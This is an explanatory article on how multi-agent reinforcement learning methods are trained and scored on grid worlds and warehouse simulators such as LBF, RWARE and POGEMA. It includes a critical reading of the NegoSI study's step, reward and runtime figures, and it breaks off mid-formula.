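# Benchmarking multi-agent reinforcement learning on grid worlds and warehouse simulators: what steps, reward and runtime measure and miss

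## How a team of learning agents is trained and scored

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn, by trial and error, to act in the same environment. An agent is a decision-maker, usually a small neural network that controls one robot, vehicle or game character. The designer specifies a reward, a number that the environment returns after each action, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to earn more of it. The first application in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) is a warehouse where a hundred mobile robots fetch items from storage racks for a constant stream of orders. Each robot might earn a reward for the orders it completes itself, or all of them might earn one whenever any robot completes an order.

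Researchers often compare multi-agent reinforcement learning methods on small grid games and simulated warehouses. Readers need a few definitions to understand the published scores, and a simple example can explain most of them.

### Two robots and a corridor

Suppose there are two rooms, each a column of three cells, with a one-cell corridor joining their middle cells. Robot 1 starts at the top of the left room and has to reach the top of the right room. Robot 2 starts at the bottom of the right room and has to reach the bottom of the left room. Only one robot fits in a cell, so one must let the other through first.

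The state is everything the simulator needs to compute what happens next. Here it consists of the two robots' positions, which gives 7 × 6 = 42 possible states. In each time step, every robot picks one of five actions (up, down, left, right, wait). Their two choices form the joint action, which has 25 possible values. The simulator then moves the robots. Robots stay where they are if they run into a wall or each other, or if both try to enter the same cell, though a robot may enter a cell that the other leaves in the same step.

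A robot's observation is the part of the state that its sensors detect. If each robot sees only its own cell and the adjacent cells, robot 1 at the mouth of the corridor can see that the corridor is empty, but not whether robot 2 is at the other end. Its policy, the rule for choosing an action from its observations, may therefore need past observations as well as the current one. For example, a robot that has just tried and failed to enter an empty corridor can infer that the other robot tried too.

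Suppose the team receives a reward of 1 each time a robot reaches its goal, where it then stays, and 0 otherwise. An episode is one run from the starting positions until both robots have arrived or a step limit, say 50, is reached. The return is the sum of the rewards in the episode, so a team that gets both robots to their goals earns 2. The fastest solution takes seven steps: robot 1 drives straight across in four while robot 2 waits its turn, and robot 2 arrives in step seven. No solution is faster, because the first robot to cross leaves the corridor in step three at the earliest, and the second still has four moves to make at that point.

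Most learning algorithms aim at a discounted version of the return,

r⁰ + γr¹ + γ²r² + …,

where rᵗ is the reward at time step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9 the seven-step solution is worth 0.9³ + 0.9⁶, about 1.26. If both robots idle for five steps first, the same solution is worth about 0.74. The undiscounted return is 2 either way.

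### The formal model

The standard model for this kind of interaction is the Markov game, also called the stochastic game, which goes back to work by Shapley in 1953. In the notation of Albrecht and colleagues it consists of

⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, {Rᵢ}, μ⟩.

I is the set of agents, S is the set of states, and Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) takes the environment from state s to state s′. Rᵢ(s, a, s′) is the reward agent i receives for that transition, and μ gives the probabilities of the starting states. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and rewards depend only on the present state and joint action. The agents' reward functions may be opposed (as in chess), identical, or somewhere in between. Each agent in a Markov game sees the whole state.

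The corridor robots do not, and they share one reward. The model that fits them is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) writes as

⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩.

A single reward function R replaces the separate Rᵢ. Oᵢ is the set of observations agent i can receive, and O gives the probability of each observation. H is the horizon, the number of steps before the process stops, and γ is the discount factor; a problem usually needs only one of them. A solution is a joint policy π = (π₁, …, πₙ), in which πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) is the probability that agent i chooses action aᵢ given its own observation history hᵢ. The aim is to find the joint policy with the highest expected return. At least one optimal joint policy is always deterministic, but methods that improve a policy by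 making small changes to its action probabilities need stochastic policies.

The shared reward makes the problem cooperative, but it also makes learning harder because it doesn't separate each robot's contribution. This is called the multi-agent credit assignment problem. For example, when robot 1 reaches its goal, both robots receive a reward of 1, which doesn't show that robot 2 helped by standing still.

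### Training and evaluation

During training, the agents act, the algorithm uses the resulting observations and rewards to update their networks, and the agents act again with the changed policies. Some of their actions have to be random, or they would never discover anything better than what they already do. Commonly, an agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently rates highest. In one two-agent example, Albrecht and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.05 over the first 80,000 time steps.

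To evaluate the agents, the experimenter freezes their policies, typically switches off any extra randomness used in training, and runs a set number of episodes. The score is the average return over those episodes. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) paused each training run on their larger tasks at 41 evenly spaced points and ran 100 evaluation episodes at each.

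These scores form a learning curve when plotted against training time. The horizontal axis normally counts the time steps of training, added up over all episodes. Albrecht and colleagues point out that counting episodes instead would skew the comparison, because an algorithm with long early episodes collects more data per episode and so appears to learn faster than it does. In this literature, "step" is used to measure both the length of training, which runs to millions of steps, and the length of an episode, which is seven steps in the corridor.

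Two training runs of the same program rarely give the same curve, because the networks' initial weights, the exploratory actions and, in many tasks, the starting positions are random. The computer generates these random values from a number called the random seed, so reusing a seed can reproduce a run, and a new seed gives an independent one. With one seed the corridor robots may settle on robot 1 going first, with another on robot 2, and with a third they may still be blocking each other when training stops. Experimenters therefore train several teams from scratch and plot the mean, with a shaded band for the spread. Papoudakis and colleagues used five seeds, so each point on their curves comes from 500 episodes but only five trained teams. They summarized each curve by its highest point and its average over all of training. The average also reflects how fast the team learned.

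On-policy methods got ten times as many training steps as off-policy methods, for instance 40 million against 4 million in the warehouse simulator. The extra steps were meant to compensate for the fact that on-policy methods learn only from what the current policies have just done, while off-policy methods store old experience and reuse it.

### The families of methods

Most of the methods below estimate a Q-value, Q(s, a): the discounted return to expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. Q-learning, the single-agent algorithm behind several of them, corrects its estimate after every step,

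Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where α sets the size of the correction and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state s′.

The families differ in what they do about the other agents, and one moment in the corridor brings this out. Both robots have moved to the middle of their rooms and face each other across the empty corridor cell. If exactly one enters, the crossing proceeds. If both enter or both wait, the team loses a step. With γ = 0.9 and good play afterwards, the joint Q-values are:

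| | Robot 2 enters | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 enters | 1.26 | 1.40 |
| Robot 1 waits | 1.40 | 1.26 |

Independent learners treat the other agents as part of the environment. In independent Q-learning (IQL), each agent runs Q-learning on its own observations and actions. In independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO), each agent adjusts its action probabilities directly, with a limit on how far one update can move them. Because the other agents are learning too, an agent's best action can change during training. For robot 1, entering is better when robot 2 enters less than half the time and worse when robot 2 enters more often than that. Even so, Albrecht and colleagues report that independent learners often compete well with more elaborate methods.

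The next two families use centralised training for decentralised execution. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the idea to the planning literature, where one program computed every agent's policy and each agent then carried out its own. In the learning version, training may use anything the simulator can supply, such as the other agents' policies or a joint value estimate, as long as each agent can later act using only its own history.

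Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) gives the extra information to a critic, a second network that estimates the expected return. Training compares the result of each action with this estimate to judge whether the action turned out better or worse than expected. The critic receives the state of the whole environment, so in the corridor its input includes whether robot 2 is at the far end, even when robot 1 cannot observe this. After training, the agents act without the critic.

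Value decomposition methods learn one joint Q-value from the shared reward but compute it from a separate utility for each agent, so each agent can act by choosing the action with its own highest utility. Value decomposition networks (VDN) add the utilities. QMIX combines them with another network, which can be non-linear but must make the joint value rise whenever any agent's utility rises.

Because of that condition, neither method can match all four values in the table above. A sum can match them only if the two diagonals have equal totals, but the totals are 2.52 and 2.80. QMIX cannot match them because its condition forces robot 1 to prefer the same action whatever robot 2 does. Both methods can still find a good pair of actions by rating entry higher for one robot and waiting higher for the other, but their estimates for some of the remaining pairs will be wrong.

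Equilibrium-based Q-learning keeps the full table. In Nash Q-learning, each agent maintains Q-values over joint actions for every agent, treats the table in each state as a small game, and solves it for a Nash equilibrium. This is a combination of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. The value of that equilibrium replaces the maximum in the Q-learning update. The convergence proof requires restrictive conditions on every table encountered during learning, and the agents must also select the same equilibrium. The corridor table has two good equilibria, and if each robot chooses the one in which it goes first, they block each other. The tables also grow quickly with the number of agents. Two robots with five actions each have 25 joint actions, and ten robots have nearly ten million.

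A planner computes routes from the map, the positions and the goals, using search or fixed rules, without learning from reward. For the corridor, it could search through the 42 arrangements and return the seven-step solution. Ten robots on a hundred open cells have about 6 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, which is too many to list, so practical planners need a more efficient method.

### Pathfinding, once and without end

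Such planners solve multi-agent pathfinding (MAPF), which Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, define as planning paths that several agents can follow at the same time without colliding. The usual formal version represents the floor as a graph of places (vertices) and the links between them (edges). In *A Hyper-Logical View on Multi-Agent Path Planning* (2026), a plan gives each agent a path πᵢ, here a sequence of vertices rather than a policy, that begins at its start vertex. At each time step the agent either moves along an edge or waits, and after its last move it stays where it is forever.

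Two common objectives are the makespan, which is the number of time steps until the last agent finishes, and the sum of costs, which is the total number of time steps that all agents need. The best corridor plan has a makespan of 7 and a sum of costs of 4 + 7 = 11. Stern and colleagues warn that papers use different objectives and movement rules, and sometimes state neither explicitly. These differences affect the results. The corridor would take eight steps instead of seven, for example, if a robot could not enter a cell in the same step as the other leaves it. Finding an optimal plan is NP-hard for most variants of the problem, which means that no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with its size.

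Warehouse work is continuous, and lifelong pathfinding models this by giving each agent a new goal as soon as it reaches its old one. Robot 1, for example, might reach the top of the right room and immediately have to head back to the left. Because tasks keep coming, there is no makespan, so researchers measure throughput, the number of tasks completed per time step. In a related variant, pickup and delivery, each agent must collect a load at one place and then drop it at another.

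The standard score for a learned policy is its return, which some papers call reward per episode. Albrecht and colleagues consider episode length, measured in steps, a useful addition to the return. Some comparisons also include average runtime, the real time the computation takes. A perfect corridor team takes 7 steps and earns a reward of 2, and its runtime depends on the program and the machine.

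## The grid worlds and warehouse simulators in use

The corridor team needs seven steps only because its robots can wait, turn without using a step, and lose one step, with no other penalty, when they collide. Common testbeds differ on all of these rules, so a score means little unless the reader knows which rules applied.

Most of these testbeds are grids, partly because they are fast to simulate. On one thread of a personal computer, Papoudakis and colleagues measured 0.12 to 0.26 milliseconds per time step for Level-Based Foraging, 0.45 to 0.80 for the warehouse simulator RWARE, and 0.78 to 2.49 for a set of battles in the video game StarCraft II. Over 40 million training steps, the slowest warehouse task would take about 9 hours of simulation and the slowest battle about 28 hours.

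### Small goal-reaching games

*Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) tested its algorithm on two two-player grid games. Later papers kept the format, in which each agent must get from its own starting cell to its own goal on a small map where agents are likely to get in each other's way.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Interactions by Negotiation and Knowledge Transfer* (2015) is a typical example and uses six such maps. Four come from earlier work by Melo and Veloso and have two agents, each starting on the other's goal. The other two maps, one of them for three agents, are new, and the agents' individually best routes conflict on them.

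An agent can move up, down, left or right. It receives a reward of 100 for reaching its goal, where it then stays. If it collides or tries to leave the map, it receives −10 and returns to its previous position. Any other step gives −1. Each agent receives its own reward, and the episode ends when all agents have reached their goals.

An agent that arrives in step n without a collision therefore earns 100 − (n − 1). On one of the two-agent maps, the best possible rewards are 93 and 91, for arrivals in steps 8 and 10. The reward combines speed and safety at a fixed rate, since one collision lowers it as much as ten extra steps. Agents have no wait action, so one that has to let another pass must either step aside and come back, which takes two steps, or run into a wall on purpose and lose 10.

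The rules don't specify what an agent observes. Some of the methods in the 2015 comparison give an agent only its own position and add the other agents' positions in the few places where they have to coordinate. Another method uses every agent's position throughout, so two methods on the same map may be learning from different inputs. The paper used the same actions and rewards in a simulated warehouse, and it ranked the methods by steps per episode, reward per episode and average runtime.

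### Level-Based Foraging

In Level-Based Foraging (LBF), agents collect food scattered over an open grid. Every agent and food item has a level, which is a small whole number. To collect an item, one or more agents must stand next to it and choose the pickup action in the same time step, and their levels must add up to at least the item's level. The other actions are moving in one of four directions and doing nothing. If several agents try to enter the same cell, none of them moves.

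By default an agent observes the whole grid as a list of triplets (x, y, level), one for each food item and then one for each agent, starting with itself. Papoudakis and colleagues print the observation from one moment in an 8 × 8 game with two agents and three items:

| | Position | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | (1, 4) | 2 |
| Item 2 | (3, 2) | 1 |
| Item 3 | (3, 5) | 1 |
| Agent A | (6, 6) | 2 |
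| Agent B | (4, 4) | 1 |

Agent B can reach (2, 4), the cell beside item 1, in two moves. If it tries to pick the item up there alone, nothing happens, because its level is 1 and the item's is 2. Agent A needs six moves to get next to the item but can then collect it alone, because its level is 2. If both agents are next to the item and choose pickup together, the attempt also succeeds, because their levels add up to 3.

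The reward for agent i is

rᵢ = (item level × level of agent i) / (sum of all item levels × sum of the levels of the agents loading).

The item levels here sum to 4. Agent A earns (2 × 2) / (4 × 2) = 0.5 if it collects item 1 alone. If agent B helps, A earns (2 × 2) / (4 × 3), about 0.33, and B earns about 0.17. The team earns 0.5 from the item either way, and 1 from all three items together. A therefore earns more alone, but B can get a share of this item only by joining in. *The Multi-Robot Warehouse and Level-Based Foraging Environments*, an introduction by the developers, accordingly describes the game as a mixture of cooperation and competition. In another setting, all agents receive the same reward, which removes the competition but introduces the credit assignment problem.

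When sight is set to 2, an agent observes only the 5 × 5 square around it, and anything outside the square appears as (−1, −1, 0). In the cooperative-only variant, all agents must take part in every pickup. None of the nine algorithms in the benchmark by Papoudakis and colleagues learned this variant with three or more agents.

An episode ends when the agents have collected all the food or reached the step limit, which the experimenter sets. *Multi-Agent Learning Environments*, an overview from the same research group, describes a 10 × 10 task with a limit of 25 steps. Two agents often can't collect everything in that time, so they do best to spread out. The example command from Papoudakis and colleagues for the 8 × 8 game sets the limit at 50 steps.

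### RWARE

The Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE) is a grid with blocks of shelves, corridors between them, and goal cells at the bottom that represent workstations. At any time, a fixed number of shelves are on request. A robot has to find a requested shelf, drive underneath it, load it and carry it to a goal cell. In the warehouses RWARE imitates, a person would then take the goods off the shelf. The robot has to return the shelf to an empty storage place before it can load another.

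The team receives a reward of 1 for each requested shelf that arrives at a goal cell and nothing for any other part of the cycle. A new randomly drawn request immediately replaces the old one. Episodes last 500 steps by default.

In RWARE, a robot can turn left or right, move one cell forward, load or unload, or do nothing. Each quarter turn takes a time step, so routes with corners take more steps than on other grids. Robot 1 in the corridor example drives down one cell, right two and up one, which would take six steps in RWARE instead of four, even if the robot started facing down. An empty robot can pass under shelves, but a loaded one has to keep to the corridors, so the trip back is often longer.

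By default, each robot sees the 3 × 3 square centred on itself, as a list of 71 numbers. Eight describe the robot: its two coordinates, whether it is carrying a shelf, four numbers for the direction it faces, and whether it is on a path, where it may not put a shelf down. The other 63 describe the nine cells, with seven numbers per cell for whether a robot is there, which way it faces, whether there is a shelf, and whether that shelf has been requested.

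A robot can therefore detect that a shelf is requested only when the shelf is at most one cell away. Its observation doesn't mark the goal cells either, but it does include the robot's own coordinates. Since the layout stays the same, a network can learn during training where the goals are.

Two robots cannot be in the same cell. When several try to enter one, the simulator picks the move that allows the most movement overall. Suppose robots A and B both try to enter the same free cell, while robot C is behind A and trying to move into A's current cell. The simulator moves A, because C can then move too, and B stays where it is. If no robot is holding up others, the choice is arbitrary. Blocked robots lose the step but receive no other penalty.

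RWARE is hard to learn because robots must complete a long chain of actions before they receive any reward. A robot that acts at random will almost never find a requested shelf, load it, carry it around the standing shelves and reach a goal cell. Until some robot does all of this, every reward is 0.

### One name, several tasks

*Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE)*, the documentation for version 2.0.0 of the software, lists four standard sizes, from tiny (10 × 11 cells) to large (16 × 29), and users can also draw their own layouts. By default there are as many requests as robots. The "easy" setting doubles the number of requests and the "hard" setting halves it. With two robots, that makes four requests or one, so a robot that loads a shelf at random is four times as likely to pick a requested one in the easy setting. Most of these choices appear in the task's name. For example, rware-tiny-2ag-hard-v2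 is version 2 of the tiny warehouse with two robots and one request. The version number goes up when the developers change the rules or fix errors, so scores from different versions may not be comparable.

A separate setting determines whether the reward for a delivery goes to the robot that made it or to every robot on the team. *Multi-Agent Learning Environments* classifies RWARE as "collaborative", meaning that the robots' aims agree but their rewards differ. Papoudakis and colleagues gave all robots the same reward, and they attributed the limited size of their warehouse tasks to the algorithms' inability to divide such a rare shared reward among the robots. They expected that individual rewards might make harder tasks feasible.

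InstaDeep's *RobotWarehouse Environment* is a second version of RWARE. It belongs to Jumanji, a collection of environments written in JAX, a programming library for fast computation on graphics processors. The warehouse, actions and delivery cycle are much the same as in the original, but the episode ends if two robots collide or one attempts an invalid action.

Suppose a team delivers a shelf every 50 steps and two of its robots collide at step 120. In the original, one robot waits a step and the team finishes with about 10 deliveries. In the Jumanji version, the collision ends the episode after 2 deliveries. A cautious policy that looks slow in the original could therefore earn more reward in Jumanji than a faster, less careful one.

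*Differences in performance using Jumanji's version of RWARE*, a note from the developers of the Mava library of learning algorithms, reports that the early ending appeared to make the task harder. Agents got stuck with policies under which no episode reached its full length. To investigate, the developers ran IPPO and MAPPO on a third variant, in which the episode continues and robots may occupy the same cell. That variant is closer to the original, but collisions have no consequences.

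The two main versions differ in other ways too. InstaDeep's standard task has four robots and eight requests, which is the original's "easy" ratio. Robots in InstaDeep's version always share the reward, and they also receive a list of currently legal actions, which the original's 71-number observation does not include.

Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026) treat each configuration as a separate task in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They define an RWARE task by its layout and number of robots, and they vary the number of agents and the highest agent level in LBF. Their models trained on a single task did poorly on others from the same environment, which suggests that a result "on RWARE" may hold only for the configuration that produced it.

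### POGEMA

*POGEMA* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2024) is a testbed for pathfinding alone. Its grids contain only free cells, blocked cells, agents and goals, with no shelves or food. At each time step, an agent waits or moves to an adjacent cell.

An agent's observation consists of three square tables of zeros and ones centred on the agent. Each is 2R + 1 cells wide, where R is a viewing radius that the user sets. One table marks obstacles, one marks other agents and one marks the agent's own goal. If the goal is out of view, the mark goes on the edge of the table in the goal's direction. With R = 5, the tables are 11 × 11 and the observation has 363 entries. The agent can tell roughly where its goal is, but not which route around the obstacles leads there or where its neighbours are headed.

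Many users add to this observation. For instance, some methods compute a route to the goal with an ordinary search algorithm and give it to the agent as another table. The learned policy then mainly has to deal with the other agents, which is a different problem from having to find the route too.

If an agent tries to enter an obstacle or leave the map, the simulator cancels the move. If two or more agents choose the same cell, it cancels all of their moves, as in the corridor. An optional rule lets one of them enter.

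POGEMA has a one-shot and a lifelong mode. In the one-shot mode, each agent has a single goal, and the user chooses whether agents stay on the map or disappear when they first reach it. If they stay, the episode succeeds only when all agents are at their goals at the same time, so an agent that has stopped in a narrow passage may have to move out again to let others through. If they disappear, crowded maps get easier as the episode goes on. In the lifelong mode, agents do not know their next goal in advance, and the episode runs to its step limit.

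The standard reward is 1 when an agent reaches a goal and 0 otherwise. A shared version gives every agent the number of goals reached in each time step divided by the number of agents.

RWARE comes with a handful of fixed layouts, whereas POGEMA generates new maps, including fields of random obstacles, mazes with corridors one cell wide, and warehouses. It also includes city maps of 256 × 256 cells and small hand-made puzzles that agents can solve only by cooperating. It can simulate more than a thousand agents. Skrynnik and colleagues compared both learning methods and planners on it, which few MARL testbeds make easy.

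### Testbeds for more specific questions

*Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) introduces the Spatial Task Allocation Testbed (STAT), which lets researchers study how a team divides up its work by leaving out route-finding and collisions. A free agent picks an open task, travels to it and completes it before becoming free again. If several agents pick the same task, the closest one gets it and the others stand idle for a time step. The reward combines a penalty for every step with a bonus for each completed task that depends on when the team completes it. When n agents are free and m tasks are open, there are mⁿ possible joint choices, so four agents and six tasks give 1,296.

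Flatland simulates trains on a grid of tracks. Each train has to reach its own station and can change direction only where the tracks allow it, so two trains that meet head-on on a single track are stuck. The software generates new rail networks for training and testing. Trains can also have different speeds and break down at random, which is unusual for a grid world.

Harvest and Cleanup are designed so that a greedy agent can do well for itself while the group's total reward falls. Agents in both games earn a reward for each apple they eat. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, and a patch does not recover once agents have eaten every apple in it. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents spend time clearing pollution from a river, which earns them no reward.

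Pshenitsyn, Panov and Skrynnik (2025), in *CAMAR*, drop the grid altogether. Their agents are discs on a continuous plane that have to reach their goals without touching obstacles or each other. In one of the two motion models, an agent chooses a force, and its velocity v changes according to

v(t + dt) = (1 − damping) · v(t) + (fᵃ + fᶜ) / m · dt,

where dt is the length of a time step, fᵃ is the force the agent chooses, fᶜ pushes it away from anything it overlaps and m is its mass. A maximum speed also applies. An agent that stops pushing keeps rolling: with a damping of 0.25, a speed of 1 falls to 0.75, 0.56 and 0.42 over the next three updates. The other model imitates a robot with two driven wheels and sets the forward and turning speeds directly, within limits, so it has no gradual acceleration.

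In CAMAR, each agent observes the nearest objects and the direction of its goal. At each time step, it earns 0.5 if it is at its goal and another 0.5 if all agents are at theirs, and it loses 1 for a collision. It also earns a reward for moving towards its goal. CAMAR generates many kinds of map and has its own protocol for testing on new maps and team sizes.

The table compares the usual settings, most of which users can change.

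| Testbed | Agents | An agent sees | Reward | Maps | Episode ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-reaching games | 2–3 | Depends on the method | Dense: every step | Fixed | When all agents arrive |
| LBF | 2–5 | Whole grid, or 5 × 5 cells | Sparse: food collected | Open grid, random placement | When the food is gone, or at the step limit |
| RWARE, original | Up to 20 | 3 × 3 cells | Very sparse: deliveries | Fixed layouts, random requests | After 500 steps |
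| RWARE, Jumanji | 4 | Nearby cells and legal actions | Very sparse: deliveries | Fixed layout, random requests | On a collision or invalid action, or at the step limit |
| POGEMA | Up to 1,000 or more | Square of chosen size | Sparse: goals reached | Generated | One-shot: when all agents arrive, or at the step limit. Lifelong: at the step limit |
| Flatland | Up to 1,000 or more | Whole network or part of it | Varies by version | Generated | When all trains arrive, or at the step limit |
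| Harvest, Cleanup | Often 5 | Area around the agent | Each apple eaten | Fixed | At the step limit |
| CAMAR | 8 or 32 in the main tests | Nearest objects | Dense: every step | Generated | At the step limit |

### What a grid leaves out

On a grid, a robot is always in exactly one cell, and a move takes one time step. Real robots move continuously, and they need time and space to speed up and brake. Suppose cells are one metre wide and a robot drives at one metre per second, so a time step is one second. If the robot speeds up and brakes at half a metre per second squared, stopping and getting back to full speed adds two seconds to its trip, on top of the time it stands still. A one-step wait on the grid would therefore delay this robot by three seconds. Two plans with the same number of steps can take different amounts of real time, depending on how often the robots stop.

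Most grids also don't model turning. RWARE does, but a quarter turn takes as long as driving one cell, whether or not the robot is carrying a shelf.

Robots in a grid world never run late, because they all act at the same instant and every move the simulator allows succeeds completely. The corridor's seven-step solution depends on this, since robot 2 enters the corridor cell in the same step that robot 1 leaves it. If a real robot 1 were half a second behind, robot 2 would hit it or have to brake. Work at the stations also takes no time. In RWARE, a robot can leave with its shelf in the step after the delivery, so no queue forms behind a slow human picker.

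Energy is also missing. The 2015 goal-reaching games describe the penalty of 1 per step as power consumption, but an agent cannot run out of power, and a real robot would use more when loaded than when empty. RWARE's 71 numbers don't include battery charge, speed or faults. Its standard maps have no charging stations, and its robots never have to leave work to recharge. RWARE's robots and POGEMA's agents also never break down and block a corridor. Among the grids described here, only Flatland has random breakdowns.

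Pshenitsyn and colleagues argue that discrete environments cannot represent the smooth motion that matters in real applications. Their simulator, CAMAR, includes continuous positions, speed limits and, in one of its motion models, inertia. Its equations of motion omit battery charge, late execution and breakdowns.

Skrynnik and colleagues defend the simplification, arguing that the grid isolates the central difficulty of moving many robots, which is coordinating them to avoid collisions and still arrive quickly. They also cite work on transferring grid plans to real robots with limited acceleration and imprecise movements. This defence is reasonable for planners, because another program can adjust their routes before the robots set off. A learned policy produces no finished route to adjust, so the policy itself has to cope with a robot that is late or has stopped.

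## Steps per episode

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Interactions by Negotiation and Knowledge Transfer* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2015) introduced a learning method called NegoSI and compared it with three others, using six goal-reaching maps and a simulated warehouse. Steps, reward and runtime often favour different methods in this study, so it helps show what a step count can establish.

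### The NegoSI study

NegoSI relies on the fact that warehouse robots only need to consider each other when they are close together. Each agent first trains alone to learn the best route to its goal. The agents then train together, initially following these routes. When an agent receives a different reward than it did alone, typically because it has collided, it marks that action in that position as dangerous, and the agents exchange their positions and actions. If the same situation comes up again, they choose their actions jointly.

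To choose a joint action, each agent lists those worth at least as much to it as its worst Nash equilibrium. The agents keep the joint actions that appear on every list. If there are none, they fall back on a weaker equilibrium that always exists. They then discard the candidates with a below-average total value and choose the one whose values are most equal. Suppose three candidates are worth (10, 2), (7, 6) and (3, 3) to two agents. The totals are 12, 13 and 6, with an average of about 10.3, so the agents discard (3, 3) and choose (7, 6).

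An agent starts with values for these joint actions that are the sum of two older estimates, instead of learning them from zero. One estimate comes from when the agent trained alone, and the other from practice on an empty 5 × 5 grid, where agents only had to learn to avoid each other.

The study compares its method with three others. CQ-learning also detects where agents get in each other's way, but each agent then takes the action that looks best for itself. In NegoQ-VFT, agents negotiate an equilibrium in every joint state, not only in the dangerous ones. IL-VFT uses independent learners. In both VFT ("value function transfer") methods, agents start with values from earlier learning. All methods trained for 2,000 iterations on each map and 8,000 in the warehouse, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

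The table gives the average number of steps in the last training episode.

| Map | CQ-learning | IL-VFT | NegoQ-VFT | NegoSI | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 8.91 | 13.11 | 8.36 | **7.48** | 6 |
| SUNY | 10.70 | **10.38** | 12.98 | 10.92 | 10 |
| MIT | 19.81 | **18.67** | 19.81 | 21.29 | 18 |
| PENTAGON | 15.32 | 14.18 | **8.55** | 10.30 | 8 |
| GW_nju | 12.65 | **10.94** | 10.95 | 12.11 | 10 |
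| GWa3 (three agents) | 8.65 | 11.40 | **8.31** | 8.87 | 8 |

NegoSI needed the fewest steps on ISR and the most on MIT. It came second on PENTAGON and third on the other three maps. Averaged over the six maps, NegoQ-VFT took 17% more steps than the optimum, NegoSI 19%, CQ-learning 32% and IL-VFT 43%. Zhou and colleagues write that on the maps other than ISR, NegoSI took between 105.1% and 120.4% of the steps of "the best solution". These percentages are consistent with "the best solution" meaning the best tested method. Relative to the optimum, the range is 109% to 129%.

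The study doesn't report how much the 50 runs differed. CQ-learning's average of 15.32 steps on PENTAGON could mean that most teams took about 15 steps, or that 45 teams found the optimal 8 steps and five got stuck and took about 81. The published algorithm has no step limit, so a few stuck teams can raise the average considerably.

The study mostly presents rewards as curves but gives final values for GW_nju, where the optimum is 93 for one agent and 91 for the other. NegoSI's agents earned 91.39 and 90.09, and NegoQ-VFT's earned 91.27 and 91.25. On GWa3, NegoSI had the highest reward throughout training, although two other methods finished in fewer steps. On MIT, where NegoSI was slowest, all four methods ended with a reward of about 80.

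IL-VFT had the shortest runtime on five of the six maps. NegoSI was slower than CQ-learning on all six maps but faster than NegoQ-VFT on all except ISR.

The warehouse was a grid of 16 × 21 cells, each half a metre wide, with shelves that robots could not drive under. In one test, two robots had 30 random transport tasks each, and in another, three robots had 10 each. In these tests, Zhou and colleagues compared NegoSI only with CQ-learning. They estimated that NegoQ-VFT would need 4,291 gigabytes of memory, and they considered IL-VFT unlikely to converge.

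| | CQ-learning | NegoSI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, two robots | 456.9 | 449.9 | −1.5% |
| Steps, three robots | 177.3 | 168.7 | −4.9% |
| Runtime, two robots | 3,606 s | 2,227 s | −38% |
| Runtime, three robots | 2,814 s | 1,352 s | −52% |

With NegoSI, two robots completed the 30 tasks in 1.5% fewer steps. If a robot covers one cell per second, this saves seven seconds out of about seven and a half minutes. The paper says the robots needed "38% less time to complete all the tasks", but that figure is the difference in the program's runtime, which the paper attributes to the time spent searching its list of dangerous situations.

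### What the three numbers support

Zhou and colleagues conclude that NegoSI does well on convergence, scalability, fairness and coordination. They infer all four from steps, rewards and runtime.

A method converges when its learning curve levels off, and the study's main evidence for this is the step curves. CQ-learning's curve was less stable on three maps, which supports the claim that NegoSI converges better. However, a method can converge on a poor policy. The study reports that IL-VFT converged quickly on every map except SUNY, but on ISR it ended at more than twice the optimal number of steps.

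The evidence for scalability is NegoSI's high reward on GWa3, the only map with three agents, and its results in the three-robot warehouse. NegoSI's runtime was nearly three times CQ-learning's on GWa3 but about half in the warehouse. Even the results that favour NegoSI only cover an increase from two agents to three.

The study cites small differences between the agents' rewards as evidence of fairness but doesn't compute a fairness index. On GW_nju, the difference was 1.30 for NegoSI and 0.02 for NegoQ-VFT. Averages over 50 runs are weak evidence of fairness. If the agent that goes first earns 93 and the other earns 91, and each agent goes first in half of the runs, both average 92 even though their rewards differed in every run.

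The claim about coordination also relies on rewards, since a team that collides often earns less, and the study doesn't count collisions. On GW_nju, NegoQ-VFT needed fewer steps than NegoSI and earned a slightly higher total reward, 182.52 against 181.48. Zhou and colleagues still credit NegoSI with better coordination on this map, because its agents settled on a fixed arrangement in which one always takes its best route and the other avoids it. That may well be a safer policy, but steps, reward and runtime don't measure its safety.

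### How steps and reward overlap

With the 2015 study's rewards (100 for the goal, −10 for a collision, −1 for any other step), an agent that arrives in step T after c collisions earns

100 − 10c − (T − 1 − c) = 101 − T − 9c.

For a given arrival time, a collision lowers the reward by the same amount as nine extra steps. The collision also takes a step, which T already counts, so an agent that avoids it altogether gains 10 in reward.

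This formula assumes that an agent receives no step penalties after it arrives. The paper doesn't state this, but the optimal rewards on GW_nju confirm it. The optimal episode there lasts 10 steps. If both agents were penalized until the end, neither could earn more than 100 − 9 = 91. One of them earns 93, so it must have arrived in step 8 and received no penalties after that.

For a team of two, the total reward is

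202 − (T₁ + T₂) − 9(c₁ + c₂),

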